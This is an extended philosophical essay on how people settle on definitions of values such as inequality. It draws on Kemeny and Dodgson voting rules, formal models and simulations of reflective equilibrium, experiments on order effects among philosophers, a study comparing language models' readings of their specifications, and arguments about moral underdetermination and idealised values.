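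Finding the best option can be hard because good things combine in unpredictable ways. Stenseke's example is a salad bar with 30 ingredients. There are 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and someone who judged one per second would need 34 years to find the best. Taking every ingredient that tastes good on its own requires only 30 judgements, but some of those ingredients may taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. A charitable fund with 30 possible projects has the same problem if a clinic is of little use without a road. Finding the best set is hard even if someone can tell at once how much good any given set would do. Following rules can also be difficult, because working out what they imply can take too long or be impossible in principle. Learning to be virtuous from examples has difficulties too. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

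Even so, chess players can calculate the best move exactly when few pieces remain, and test their rules of thumb against the answers. Kemeny's rule has small cases too. Four candidates have only 24 rankings, so a teacher can mark pupils' work, and a critic can show that a clerk's shortcut picks the wrong winner. Oesterheld has no such test. He says that his definition is not immediately applicable even to simulated cellular automata. A pupil can learn the equations, but a teacher has no verdicts to mark her answers against. If two advisers follow opposite rules of thumb for estimating the total, neither can show that the other is wrong.

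A definition that cannot be computed is a serious problem for anyone seeking reflective equilibrium, since she has no verdicts to compare with her own. But she can still judge the definition by its principles. Oesterheld's utility functions range over whole histories, so one can see without calculation that a structure's preferences still count after it is gone. Someone who thinks the wishes of the dead don't matter can reject the definition for that reason alone. Similarly, one can prove that a candidate who beats all the others in two-way contests comes first under Kemeny's rule, however many candidates there are.

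So Bales's distinction is a good defence of standards that are merely intractable, as long as we can test them through small cases or provable consequences. It is a weaker defence of a standard with no computable cases, because we can't be more confident in that standard than in the principles behind it. An anti-realist has a further difficulty, since ease of use gave her some reason to prefer one definition to another. If she still adopts a standard whose verdicts nobody can work out, she commits herself to its principles, such as counting every agent at every time, but to hardly anything about particular cases.

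### When a shortcut is a different value

People who can't apply a definition usually adopt a proxy that they can apply. Some proxies serve only to approximate the original, and others amount to a new value. One test is whether a person would drop the proxy if she could get the exact answer without effort.

Suppose the committee uses Borda's rule because the count is quick, and elects B. A member then goes through the rankings and reports that A wins under Kemeny's rule. If the others say that A should have the post, they were using Borda's rule as a shortcut. If they say that B deserves it because nobody ranked her last, Borda's rule is closer to what they meant by the will of the committee. They may also realize that they had never thought about it, and that by using the quick method they have been deciding a question of fairness without knowing it. A clerk told only to add up points can't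 notice any of this and will keep electing candidates like B.

A proxy may also be better than the original definition. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that Dodgson's rule has two awkward properties. With four or more candidates, a winner can lose because some voters moved her up in their rankings. The result can also change if each voter is joined by the same number of people who share that voter's ranking. Nicolaus Tideman proposed a simpler rule that adds up the margins by which each candidate loses her two-way contests and elects the candidate with the lowest total. This rule is easy to compute and has neither defect.

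Someone who began with Dodgson's rule and adopted Tideman's to save time might well keep Tideman's even if computing time were unlimited, because it agrees better with her judgements about what moving a candidate up should do. Respecting those judgements can conflict with matching Dodgson's scores. Caragiannis and colleagues report that if a method never makes a winner lose by moving her up, and never understates a Dodgson score, it must sometimes overstate one by a factor of at least two, or arbitrarily close to that. This holds even with unlimited computing time, so the departure from Dodgson's scores results from a moral requirement rather than from limits on computation.

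Proxies for Oesterheld's definition would warrant more suspicion. A programmer who wanted to apply it to a small simulated world could limit the search for short descriptions to an hour, ignore structures of more than 1,000 cells and stop adding up welfare after a million time steps. A mind that occupies 1,001 cells would then count only through its parts, and the welfare of anyone born after the millionth step would not count at all. If the programmer chose the limits to suit the computer's memory, whose preferences count would depend on how much memory the computer had.

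## What simulations and experiments show about settling on a definition

Someone who has found an index of inequality that she can compute still has to reconcile it with her judgements about cases. Philosophers call this the search for reflective equilibrium, and mostly describe it in metaphors. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives rules for it that are exact enough for a program to follow. Few people would repeat the search to check whether they reach the same result, but a computer can repeat it thousands of times. These runs can show how often different starting judgements lead to the same principles, and how much the result depends on the weight given to simplicity.

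### A model with three scores

The model starts from a list of sentences about one topic and a set of arguments that fix which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may be undecided about some sentences, and her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, drawn from the same list, that she uses as principles.

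Beisbart and colleagues give every combination of commitments and theory three scores. Account (A) measures how well the theory agrees with the commitments. Systematicity (S) measures how much follows from how few principles. Faithfulness (F) measures how many of her original commitments she has kept. The total is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A · A + α_S · S + α_F · F

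Each score is 1 − x², where x is a shortfall:

| Score | Shortfall x |
|---|---|
| Account | One point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication she hasn't accepted, divided by the number of sentences |
| Systematicity | The number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves |
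| Faithfulness | The number of original commitments she has reversed or dropped, divided by the number of sentences |

A sentence and its negation count as one. Because of the square, a small shortfall costs little and a large one costs a lot.

The person then keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest total. Next, she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest total. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything, which must happen eventually because the total never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

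Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences. Three are a person's initial judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters, a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and a bystander on a bridge must not shove a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five. The fourth is a possible principle, that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another. It implies the judgements about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley.

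Suppose the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Adopting the principle gives a total of 0.942, while a theory that just lists her three judgements gives 0.909, so she adopts the principle. She then brings her judgements into line with it by deciding that the bystander must not divert the trolley after all. This raises the total to 0.994, and no further step improves it.

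Freivogel also ran simulations with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44. By the model's formulas, the same person would then keep all three judgements and reject the principle:

| End point | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Total with 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, one judgement reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
| Three separate judgements, principle rejected | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |

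So her view about diverting the trolley depends on the weights. They set the exchange rate between fit and simplicity that Zhao found missing for anti-realists, but the model doesn't determine what they should be. Beisbart and colleagues mention that the method itself might require particular weights, that the right weights might vary with the topic, or that each person might be free to set her own. They note that if people are free to choose, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

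The model also simplifies in ways that affect the result. All commitments count equally, so it cannot represent a person who would give up almost anything before her judgement about the trolley. Beisbart and colleagues say that such differences in strength would be easy to add. The measure of systematicity is harder to repair. It counts principles regardless of their content, so a principle with six exceptions counts as one, and any single principle gets the top score however little follows from it. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles off the list, but as with Zhao's candidate features, somebody then has to decide in advance which ones are simple.

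### How often people end in the same place

Beisbart and colleagues first checked whether step-by-step adjustment finds the combination with the highest total. It did so in 95 per cent of 500 runs with random starting commitments and in 88 per cent of 500 runs with random weights. The procedure therefore works well as a search, but two people using it could still reach different combinations, since each person's totals depend on her own original commitments.

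Freivogel measured agreement directly, counting only full equilibria, in which the total is as high as it can be and the theory implies everything the person accepts and nothing else. Freivogel generated 13,000 imaginary topics, each with seven sentences and a random set of arguments, and gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments. In 13,621 of the 26,000 runs, the person could reach at least one full equilibrium. In 10,440 of those, or 77 per cent, she could reach only one. In the others, two options tied at some step, and the choice between them led to different full equilibria, even though her starting commitments and the weights were the same.

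Two people finish in the same place much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, 648, or 27 per cent, had the same one. Freivogel also looked at compatibility, a weaker kind of agreement in which someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibria, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end, so most pairs still contradicted each other.

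For 30 other topics, Freivogel tried every possible set of starting commitments, 2,186 for each topic. In a typical topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 distinct equilibria. Freivogel takes this as an answer to critics who say that the method can justify anything. The method does rule out many combinations, but in all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another. Learning that only about 22 sets of views survive doesn't much help someone decide whether (1, 5, 6) is more unequal than (2, 2, 8) if some of those sets include one answer and some the other.

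The figure of 27 per cent is not an estimate for real people. The simulated starting points were random, whereas two people who care about equality will usually agree from the start that a transfer from rich to poor reduces inequality. Freivogel found that simulated people who began with similar commitments tended to finish with similar ones. But real topics are larger. Freivogel mentions an attempt to justify a precautionary principle by this method that easily involved more than a hundred elements, and expects many more ties at that size. Freivogel also suggests that people who discover that others have ended up with different commitments should treat this as a reason to revise further, but the simulated people never talked to one another and so could not do this.

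Later work makes it hard to generalise even about the model. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original with three variants over a wide range of weights and starting points. The results depended so heavily on details, such as the number of sentences, that they drew no general conclusion about how well the variants perform. According to their chapter *Full RE States*, only 9 per cent of the end points in the original version were full equilibria. The share rose to 23 per cent when they replaced 1 − x² with 1 − x in the scores, and the share fell as the list of sentences grew longer. Few people would have a view about whether to square a shortfall, yet this technical choice changed the success rate by a factor of more than two.

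Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which every individual is certain to reach an equilibrium. They placed many restrictions on how people deliberate and still found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. They conclude that philosophers have underestimated how hard it is to get convergence within a person and between people at the same time.

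### What more weight on simplicity does

Freivogel repeated the simulations with five sets of weights. The table orders them by the weight on systematicity:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | One person has a single end point | Two people have the same end point | Different end points in a typical topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 55 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 33 |
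| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 22 |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 16 |

From the top row to the bottom row, agreement between two people more than doubles and the number of end points falls by about 70 per cent. Freivogel attributes much of the agreement the method produces to systematicity. If people consider only theories with few principles and many implications, they have fewer ways to differ.

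But the top row also has by far the highest weight on faithfulness, and people who stay close to different starting points will naturally stay apart. The bottom three rows all have a faithfulness weight of 0.10, so they give a better idea of what systematicity does. Across these rows, the number of end points still halves, from 32 to 16, but the share of pairs with the same end point hardly changes (31, 27 and then 34 per cent). The share with compatible end points does rise (31, 31 and then 57 per cent), although the pairs in the last group were also more compatible to begin with. Simplicity seems to reduce the number of options more reliably than it leads any two people to choose the same one.

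Agreement of this sort is also poor evidence that people have found the right definition. Suppose someone gives faithfulness no weight. Any single principle then earns a perfect total of 1, provided she accepts exactly what follows from it. In the trolley example, "the bystander may divert the trolley" does as well as "one must let five people die", whatever she believed at the start. If everyone gave faithfulness no weight, they would all have the same set of best theories, but only because their original judgements didn't count.

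A realist could answer that giving systematicity a moderate weight might help people correct their mistakes, as in Zhao's argument from probability. The simulations can't test this, because their imaginary topics have no correct answers to compare the end points with. To test it, a programmer could pick a true theory, generate starting judgements from it with a known error rate, and count how often each set of weights recovers the theory. But the result would depend on how simple the programmer made the true theory, which is what realists and their critics disagree about.

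### Whether the first principle to fit wins

*Why Do We Engage in Moral Simplification?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that we accept moral systems that contradict some of our intuitions because we follow a psychological rule of thumb. When most of our intuitions about a subject fit a pattern and a few don't, we treat the few as errors and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This works well in geometry, where our impressions of which figure is bigger mostly match the calculated areas, and we are right to trust the calculation when they don't.

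The post uses this to explain why people end up with systems as different as utilitarianism and egoism. They may have started with different intuitions, or with the same intuitions but met the theories in a different order. If each person accepts the first system that fits their intuitions well enough, and that system then changes the intuitions that didn't fit, later systems will look worse than they would have at the start.

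The model of Beisbart and colleagues doesn't show this effect as it stands, because the person compares all possible theories at every step. It does with one change to one of their examples. The example has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgements, a to e. P implies a, b and c and contradicts d. Q implies c, d and e and contradicts b. A woman starts with all five judgements, so each principle contradicts one of them and has no implication for another. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, either principle would give her a total of 0.952.

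Now suppose she has heard only of P. She adopts it, reverses her judgement d and drops e, and her total rises to 0.992. When a friend then tells her about Q, she compares it with her revised judgements and rejects it because it scores only 0.791. If she had heard of Q first, she would have rejected P by the same margin.

She can escape this if she has kept a record of her five original judgements, since P and Q still fit those equally well. The same precaution applies to someone who learned the Gini index as a student and has used it for twenty years. If the index matches her sense of inequality almost perfectly, that may be because it shaped that sense. Her reactions from before she learned it would be better evidence.

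The example also shows how easily a harmless conviction can be lost in the model. P doesn't contradict e, and the woman drops e only because P doesn't imply it. Dropping it improves her score by about 0.001, and only because the weight on account is more than three times the weight on faithfulness. If she raised the weight on faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.12, taking the difference from systematicity, she would keep e as a separate conviction that her theory doesn't explain.

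Some commenters on the post doubt that people change as much as it supposes. One thinks we keep acting for our old, complicated reasons and profess a simple system because it helps us win arguments and allies. The same commenter later adds that we sometimes change our professed morality to justify what we already wanted to do. Another suggests that we reclassify the intuitions that don't fit rather than discard them. For example, someone who valued promises for their own sake might become a utilitarian and say that keeping them makes people happier. She would judge cases nearly as she did before, and only her explanation would change.

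### Experiments on order

The experiments that come closest to testing whether this happens to real people concern the order in which people consider moral cases. In the trolley problem, many people who think it permissible to divert the trolley think it wrong to push someone in front of it. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, notes that answers to such cases can vary substantially with the order of the cases, and cites work by Lombrozo from 2009.

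*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of scenarios affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two other groups. The scenarios concerned the role of luck in blame, the difference between acts and omissions, and the doctrine of double effect, which holds roughly that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Most early experiments had tested people without philosophical training, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, so philosophers might still have proved able to resist such influences because they know the cases well and have had years to think about them.

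Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked the philosophers about general principles related to the scenarios, and found that the order of the scenarios had substantially influenced which principles they endorsed. For anyone choosing a definition, this result is more important than the earlier one. The explanation may be that a philosopher who starts with the trolley approves of diverting it, then condemns pushing, and needs something like the doctrine of double effect to explain the difference. A philosopher who condemns pushing first may feel awkward about then approving of the diversion, and so may have less of a difference to explain.

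In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) added a well-known puzzle about a disease, which describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. Wording and order again influenced philosophers no less than other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the scenario didn't reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among those who said they knew the cases, had a stable opinion beforehand or were experts on the issues.

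These results support one part of the hypothesis in the LessWrong post. People's general principles can depend on the order in which things happened to come up, and neither expertise nor pausing to think reliably prevents this. The results also suggest that a stable opinion is not a reliable sign of having reached equilibrium, since people who reported stable opinions were just as easy to influence.

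But the experiments varied the order of cases, while the hypothesis is about the order of theories. In the first study, cases influenced principles, but the post's argument requires influence in both directions. A changed answer on a questionnaire also doesn't show that somebody's values have changed permanently. In a closer test, researchers would ask participants to rank twenty pairs of income distributions, teach half the participants the Gini index and the other half Atkinson's, and teach each group the other index a month later. If the hypothesis is right, each group's own rankings should move towards the index it learned first and still be closer to it a year later.

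Even that wouldn't show whether people want their values to be simple. They might stay with the first index out of habit, or because it is easy to use. Separating these motives would require offering people two indices that match their rankings equally well and are equally easy to apply, but one of which rests on a simpler principle. Schwitzgebel and Cushman weren't asking that question, and the simulations assume how much weight a person puts on simplicity.

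### Different readers of one written statement

When someone writes down her values for others to follow, we can see how much the text leaves open by giving it to several readers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did something similar with twelve language models from four companies in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Such companies write documents called specifications, which set out the principles their models should follow, and use them in training. The researchers drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and used language models to write more than 300,000 requests in which the two values in a pair conflict.

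The researchers scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). More than 220,000 requests led to significant disagreement between at least two of the models, and more than 70,000 led to substantial disagreement among most of them. The requests were designed to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't indicate how often models disagree in ordinary use. The twelve models also didn't all follow the same document, so some of the disagreement must come from the companies' different aims.

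Five of the models came from OpenAI and shared its published specification. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the answers complied with it, and took the majority verdict. The judges found all five answers non-compliant for 0.7 per cent of the requests on which the five models disagreed least, and for 9.7 per cent of those on which they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to principles that contradict each other, so that a model breaks one by helping and another by refusing.

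The judges also differed about what the document required. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72 per cent of answers on average. Since the judges found fault with roughly 40 per cent of answers, they would have agreed on about 52 per cent by chance. The researchers' measure of agreement, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

All five answers can fail because the specification contradicts itself or because all five models made the same mistake. Cases in which different answers all pass are closer to the problem of several definitions that fit equally well. In one such case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. All of these answers complied with the specification, so it didn't determine which one a model should give.

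Another request was about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One answer stressed social equity and another left pricing to the market. The judges faulted both for not being objective, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that a neutral answer exists. They suggest improving a specification with more precise definitions, more examples and explicit instructions for borderline cases, all of which would make it longer.

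## What it means if several definitions survive

Suppose the woman who cares about equality has compared the indices with her judgements about cases, dropped the needlessly complicated ones and made sure she can compute the rest. She may still have more than one left. A definition is admissible if it passes every test she accepts, and philosophers call a choice underdetermined when everything that bears on it still leaves several candidates. The admissible definitions may imply that the same act is right in every situation and differ only over why. Or they may imply that different acts are right, and then she can't follow them all.

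### Agreement on every act

Imagine two officials who rank income distributions. Anna doesn't care about equality as such. She thinks an extra dollar does less good the richer its owner is, and she rates a distribution by the average logarithm of people's incomes. Ben does care about equality. He takes the average income and marks it down by Atkinson's index with ε = 1.

| Distribution | Anna's rating | Ben's rating |
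|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 1.155 | 4 × (1 − 0.206) = 3.175 |
| (1, 5, 6) | 1.134 | 4 × (1 − 0.223) = 3.107 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.693 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 |

Ben's figure is always the geometric mean of the incomes and Anna's is the logarithm of that mean, so they always agree about which distribution is better, but for different reasons. If a fire destroys most of the richest person's income and turns (2, 2, 8) into (2, 2, 2), both think things have got worse. But Ben thinks one thing has improved, because the inequality has gone, while Anna thinks nothing has improved.

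Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* studies ties of this kind. Two moral theories can fit all the same verdicts on acts but disagree about what makes the acts right, just as two scientific theories can fit all the same observations but disagree about what lies behind them. Baumann credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with the first explicit statement of this analogy, in 2017. He focuses on cases in which everyone agrees about the verdicts but the choice of theory remains open, and sets aside cases in which people's judgements are too few or too vague to decide between theories.

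### Copying another theory's verdicts

Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is. Their opponents think that some acts, such as killing, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Some philosophers nevertheless claim that they can "consequentialize" any plausible rival theory, which means building a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. As Baumann (2022) describes in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, they identify everything the rival theory treats as morally relevant, recast it as a feature of outcomes, and then assign values to outcomes so that the verdicts match.

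Suppose a rule forbids me to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing five. If all killings were equally bad, a consequentialist would tell me to kill the one. To match the rule, the builder of a consequentialist theory counts my own killings as worse, from my position, than other people's. If mine counts as −10 and each of theirs as −1, killing scores −10 and standing by scores −5, so I ought to stand by.

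The copy still fails in other cases. If the other person is about to kill twenty, standing by scores −20, and under the new theory I should kill. To match an absolute ban, the builder has to make one killing of mine worse than any number of killings by other people. Even then, if all my own killings count equally, I should kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow. To forbid that too, the builder has to make the badness of a killing depend on when I commit it.

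Robert Nozick dismissed a similar strategy as gimmicky. A later critic, Hurley, objected that the ranking of outcomes may explain nothing, since the person constructing the ranking derives it from the rule it is supposed to explain. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, a chapter of Baumann's book, replies that this is a fact about how that person found the ranking. Someone could have reached the same ranking by seeking reflective equilibrium between her judgements about outcomes and about acts.

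An opponent of consequentialism can also copy a consequentialist's verdicts by writing a long list of what to do and what to avoid. But the list may not cover a new kind of case, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. So two theories can agree on every act anyone has considered so far without agreeing on every possible act.

Derek Parfit argued for a similar kind of agreement in 2011, without any recipe. He claimed that the best versions of three moral traditions support the same principles. In the Kantian version, these are the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. In the contractualist version, they are the principles no one could reasonably reject, and in the consequentialist version, they are the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit compared the three traditions to people climbing one mountain from different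 sides. Many critics don't accept that the three agree. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants the agreement for the sake of argument and points out that the three theories still give incompatible accounts of what makes an act right.

Some philosophers deny that any real disagreement is left. W. V. Quine noted that if someone swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new theory would seem to contradict the old one but would differ only in vocabulary. James Dreier takes a similar view of consequentialist counterparts. *Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of the book, replies that we learn what an electron is from physical theory, whereas we have some grasp of a good outcome before we adopt any moral theory. Anna and Ben, for example, understand each other when they argue about whether the fire improved anything, and no translation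 would end their argument.

### The sceptical argument

Parfit hoped that agreement among the best theories would make it easier to believe in moral truth, but Baumann argues that it leads to a new kind of doubt. According to Baumann, even the best moral theory has rivals that give the same verdicts, and some of them are just as believable. If two rival theories are equally believable, we should believe neither, so we should not believe even our best moral theory. This argument applies to realists who claim that we can know moral truths, but not to those who claim only that such truths exist.

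The likelihood argument for simple moral principles can't decide between theories that give the same verdicts, though one may be simpler or better in some other way, because they make any judgement about an act equally probable. Judgements about acts therefore leave the odds between Anna's view and Ben's where they were before anyone considered a case. Only judgements about something else could shift them. For example, a person who feels sure that the fire improved nothing has a reason to side with Anna.

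That leaves simplicity as a reason to favour one theory from the start. Hedonistic utilitarianism is simple because it counts only pleasure and pain. A consequentialist theory designed to copy one with many duties loses much of that simplicity, because its account of good outcomes has to include everything those duties mention. A short list of duties also becomes less simple once it includes instructions for weighing one duty against another. Baumann finds Parfit's three theories about equally simple and concludes that one has to compare theories case by case.

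Other merits favor different sides. Consequentialists can say that it is always permissible to do what leads to the best outcome, which many people find compelling, while their opponents don't need to treat my killing someone as far worse than your doing so. The counterpart theories may not keep the consequentialist's advantage. It is plausible that I may always do what is best, but Mark Schroeder doubts that we understand what it means for an outcome to be best "relative to" me. Dreier answers with the example of a chess player who calls a move good. The move isn't good for her opponent and may do nothing for her own well-being, but it is good relative to her position in the game.

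Sceptics in the philosophy of science often share van Fraassen's view that simplicity is no sign of truth. Baumann advises moral sceptics to make the weaker claim that merits like simplicity won't single out one moral theory. A sceptic about science would have to show this separately for the best theories in each field, such as physics or biology. A moral theory usually covers all acts, so the moral sceptic needs only one equally good rival to the best theory. But Baumann admits that nobody knows which theory is best, so the claim that it has such a rival remains an informed guess.

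A realist can also say that one explanation is true even if nobody can ever find out which. The number of stars is either odd or even, whether or not we can count them. Baumann thinks morality is more like the meaning of a word, which could hardly stay unknown to everyone who speaks the language. Following Crispin Wright, he explains that our instruments and our place in the universe limit what we can learn about stars, but nothing comparable seems to stop us from learning what makes a broken promise wrong. This makes undiscoverable moral explanations look odd, but he accepts that it doesn't prove there are none.

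The realist's safest position is to keep the verdicts and give up on explaining them. Baumann objects that agreement among the theories shouldn't make us more confident in the verdicts, because at most one of the theories is true and false theories lend no support. This is clearly right about a theory built to match, but less clear in Parfit's case. If three people start from different ideas and independently reach the same verdicts, that could be evidence for the verdicts even if two of the three explain them wrongly. Baumann also objects that in science, van Fraassen's similar position of believing only what theories imply about observable things counts as anti-realism. Realists would have to explain why knowing what is right, without any idea why, is enough for realism in ethics.

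Ties of this kind are harmless to someone who only wants to know what to do. They matter more to someone who wants to know what she values for its own sake, since Ben values equality that way and Anna doesn't. They can also start to matter when people revise their definitions. If Anna and Ben learn that income is a poor measure of how well people live, Anna will look for a better measure, while Ben may keep caring about income gaps as well.

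It also isn't always obvious whether two theories agree on every act. Baumann discusses Michael Walzer's example of a president who must decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers say that she should do it but that she still wrongs him. Consequentialists who think she should do it see no wrong. The two groups give her the same advice, but they may well disagree about whether she should apologise afterwards.

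### Prediction and aim

Definitions that recommend different acts are a more urgent problem. A choice between rival scientific theories can sometimes wait for ever. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever change the odds between this theory and Einstein's. Simplicity favours Einstein's, but an engineer who corrects satellite clocks would get the same numbers from either, so it makes no practical difference which she believes. Armstrong mentions one exception, an agent that cares about angels, which might act differently depending on which theory it believed.

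All hypotheses about what someone wants are like this exception. Two of them can predict exactly the same behaviour, as the theorem about planners and rewards guarantees, and still lead a helper to do opposite things. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. A helper might conclude that he doesn't really want the coffee and drinks it only because of some weakness, and so take it away. But the helper could also conclude that the man wants heroin and is making a mistake by not trying it, since he would want more once he had, and so bring him some.

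The woman's indices describe her judgements about cases instead of predicting her behaviour, but she has the same difficulty. Suppose ε = 1.1 and ε = 1.2 fit all her judgements equally well, and she is considering a transfer that takes a dollar from one person and delivers 45 cents to another with half the income. With ε = 1.1, at least 46.7 cents must arrive to justify the transfer, so she should refuse. With ε = 1.2, 43.5 cents are enough, so she should go ahead. The engineer can use whichever theory she likes, but the woman has to decide whether to make the transfer.

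### Four ways to understand the tie

She may be ignorant of a fact. A moral realist can say that one value of ε is correct and that she doesn't know which. An anti-realist can say that the fact is about the woman herself, if her concern for equality is already more definite than she has noticed. The realist, though, again has to explain how the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 could be a moral fact that nobody can detect.

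The tie may instead be a case of indeterminacy, meaning that no fact makes one of the definitions the right one. Her concern for equality may be no more exact than the word "tall". Some questions about it would still have definite answers. If her judgements allow any ε from 0.75 to 2, for example, then (1, 5, 6) is more unequal than (2, 2, 8) on every definition they allow. Only cases where the allowed definitions disagree are indeterminate.

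Her value may also be incomplete, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs at all. An incomplete value can still be precise. She might care about exactly what the Lorenz ranking captures, and that ranking doesn't order two distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. Any index that ranks such a pair goes beyond what she values. If her value is indeterminate instead, she may have a complete ranking in mind without there being a fact about which one it is.

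Finally, she may have to choose. On this view, nothing she can discover will tell her whether to use 1.1 or 1.2, and by adopting one she decides what to care about from now on. Someone who accepts that her value is indeterminate or incomplete can take this view too, but she could instead look for a way to act without choosing between the definitions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences, where a gap is a pair of options neither of which she finds at least as good as the other. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, and typically exist because the person hasn't reflected enough or lacks information. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which. The third kind can't be filled at all, usually because the options differ in ways that can't be compared on a common scale. The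 entry's example is someone who can't say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

If a gap in a person's preferences can be filled in only one way, the person doesn't yet know what they prefer, but if it can be filled in several ways, they have to choose. A gap between options 1.1 and 1.2 could be of either kind. It can probably be filled, because both options concern the same dollars and the same people. Gaps where equality conflicts with friendship are more likely to be impossible to fill. This distinction applies only to what a person prefers, so a realist can still hold that there is a moral fact about the panda and the pyramids even if nobody could ever form a preference between them.

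Having no preference is also different from being indifferent. If the woman were exactly indifferent about the transfer when 45 cents arrive, she would favour it when 46 cents arrive. If she still can't say, she isn't indifferent, but she may either have no preference or not know what it is. A better way to tell these apart would be for her to return to the question several times after considering different cases. If she always ends up near 1.2, she has probably discovered a preference she already had. If her answer depends on which cases she considered first, as philosophers' answers did in the experiments on order, it seems more likely that she had no settled preference and could form any of several.

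The readings have different implications for whether she can be mistaken when she adopts 1.2:

| Why several definitions survive | Is adopting 1.2 a mistake? | What else would be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of a fact | Yes, if the correct value is 1.1, even if nobody can ever show it | Being certain of 1.2 without evidence |
| Indeterminacy | No | Adopting 0.2, which her judgements exclude, or claiming that 1.2 alone is correct |
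| Incomplete value | No, unless she thinks her existing value required it | Treating the silence about a pair as a judgement that the two are equally good |
| A choice still to make | No, as long as it respects what she already cares about | Approving a transfer later when only 43 cents arrive, without having changed her mind |

So even if no fact favours 1.2, she can still make mistakes. She might get the incomes wrong, make an arithmetic error or forget a judgement that would have excluded one of the candidates. But if she does all of this correctly, she can't pick the wrong number.

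### Asking an idealised self

Many anti-realists hope to restore that possibility without believing in independent moral facts. They hold that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value, such as one who knew all the facts and had thought about them for a very long time. If they are right, there may be an answer to whether the woman should use 1.1 or 1.2, even if she doesn't know it.

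*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that, without strong assumptions about the facts, an idealised self doesn't provide the privileged standard of value that supporters of this view want. Carlsmith used to treat the view as roughly his best guess, but the paper raises three problems for it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

The woman's case shows how indeterminacy arises. One idealised version of her might study the statistics of poverty for a century and settle on 1.1. Another might live for a year with each of a hundred poor families before opening a book, and settle on 1.9. Both end up knowing all the relevant facts, and neither makes an error in reasoning. They disagree about the transfer that delivers 45 cents, so telling her to do what her idealised self would want gives her no answer.

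To get a single answer from her idealised self, someone choosing among definitions would have to say which way of idealising counts. She can't settle that by asking her idealised self, because she can't identify that self until she has picked a way of idealising. Asking the different versions of herself won't help either if each recommends the way that produced it. The question of which definition to adopt has become the question of which way of idealising to adopt, and as before, she can discover the answer, choose it or leave the question unanswered.

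In Freivogel's simulations, some of the imaginary people could reach several equilibria from the same starting point, and real people have far more ways to learn and reflect than the model allows. This makes it harder to defend the view by assuming that all sensible procedures would lead to the same place, though that could be true of some people and some questions.

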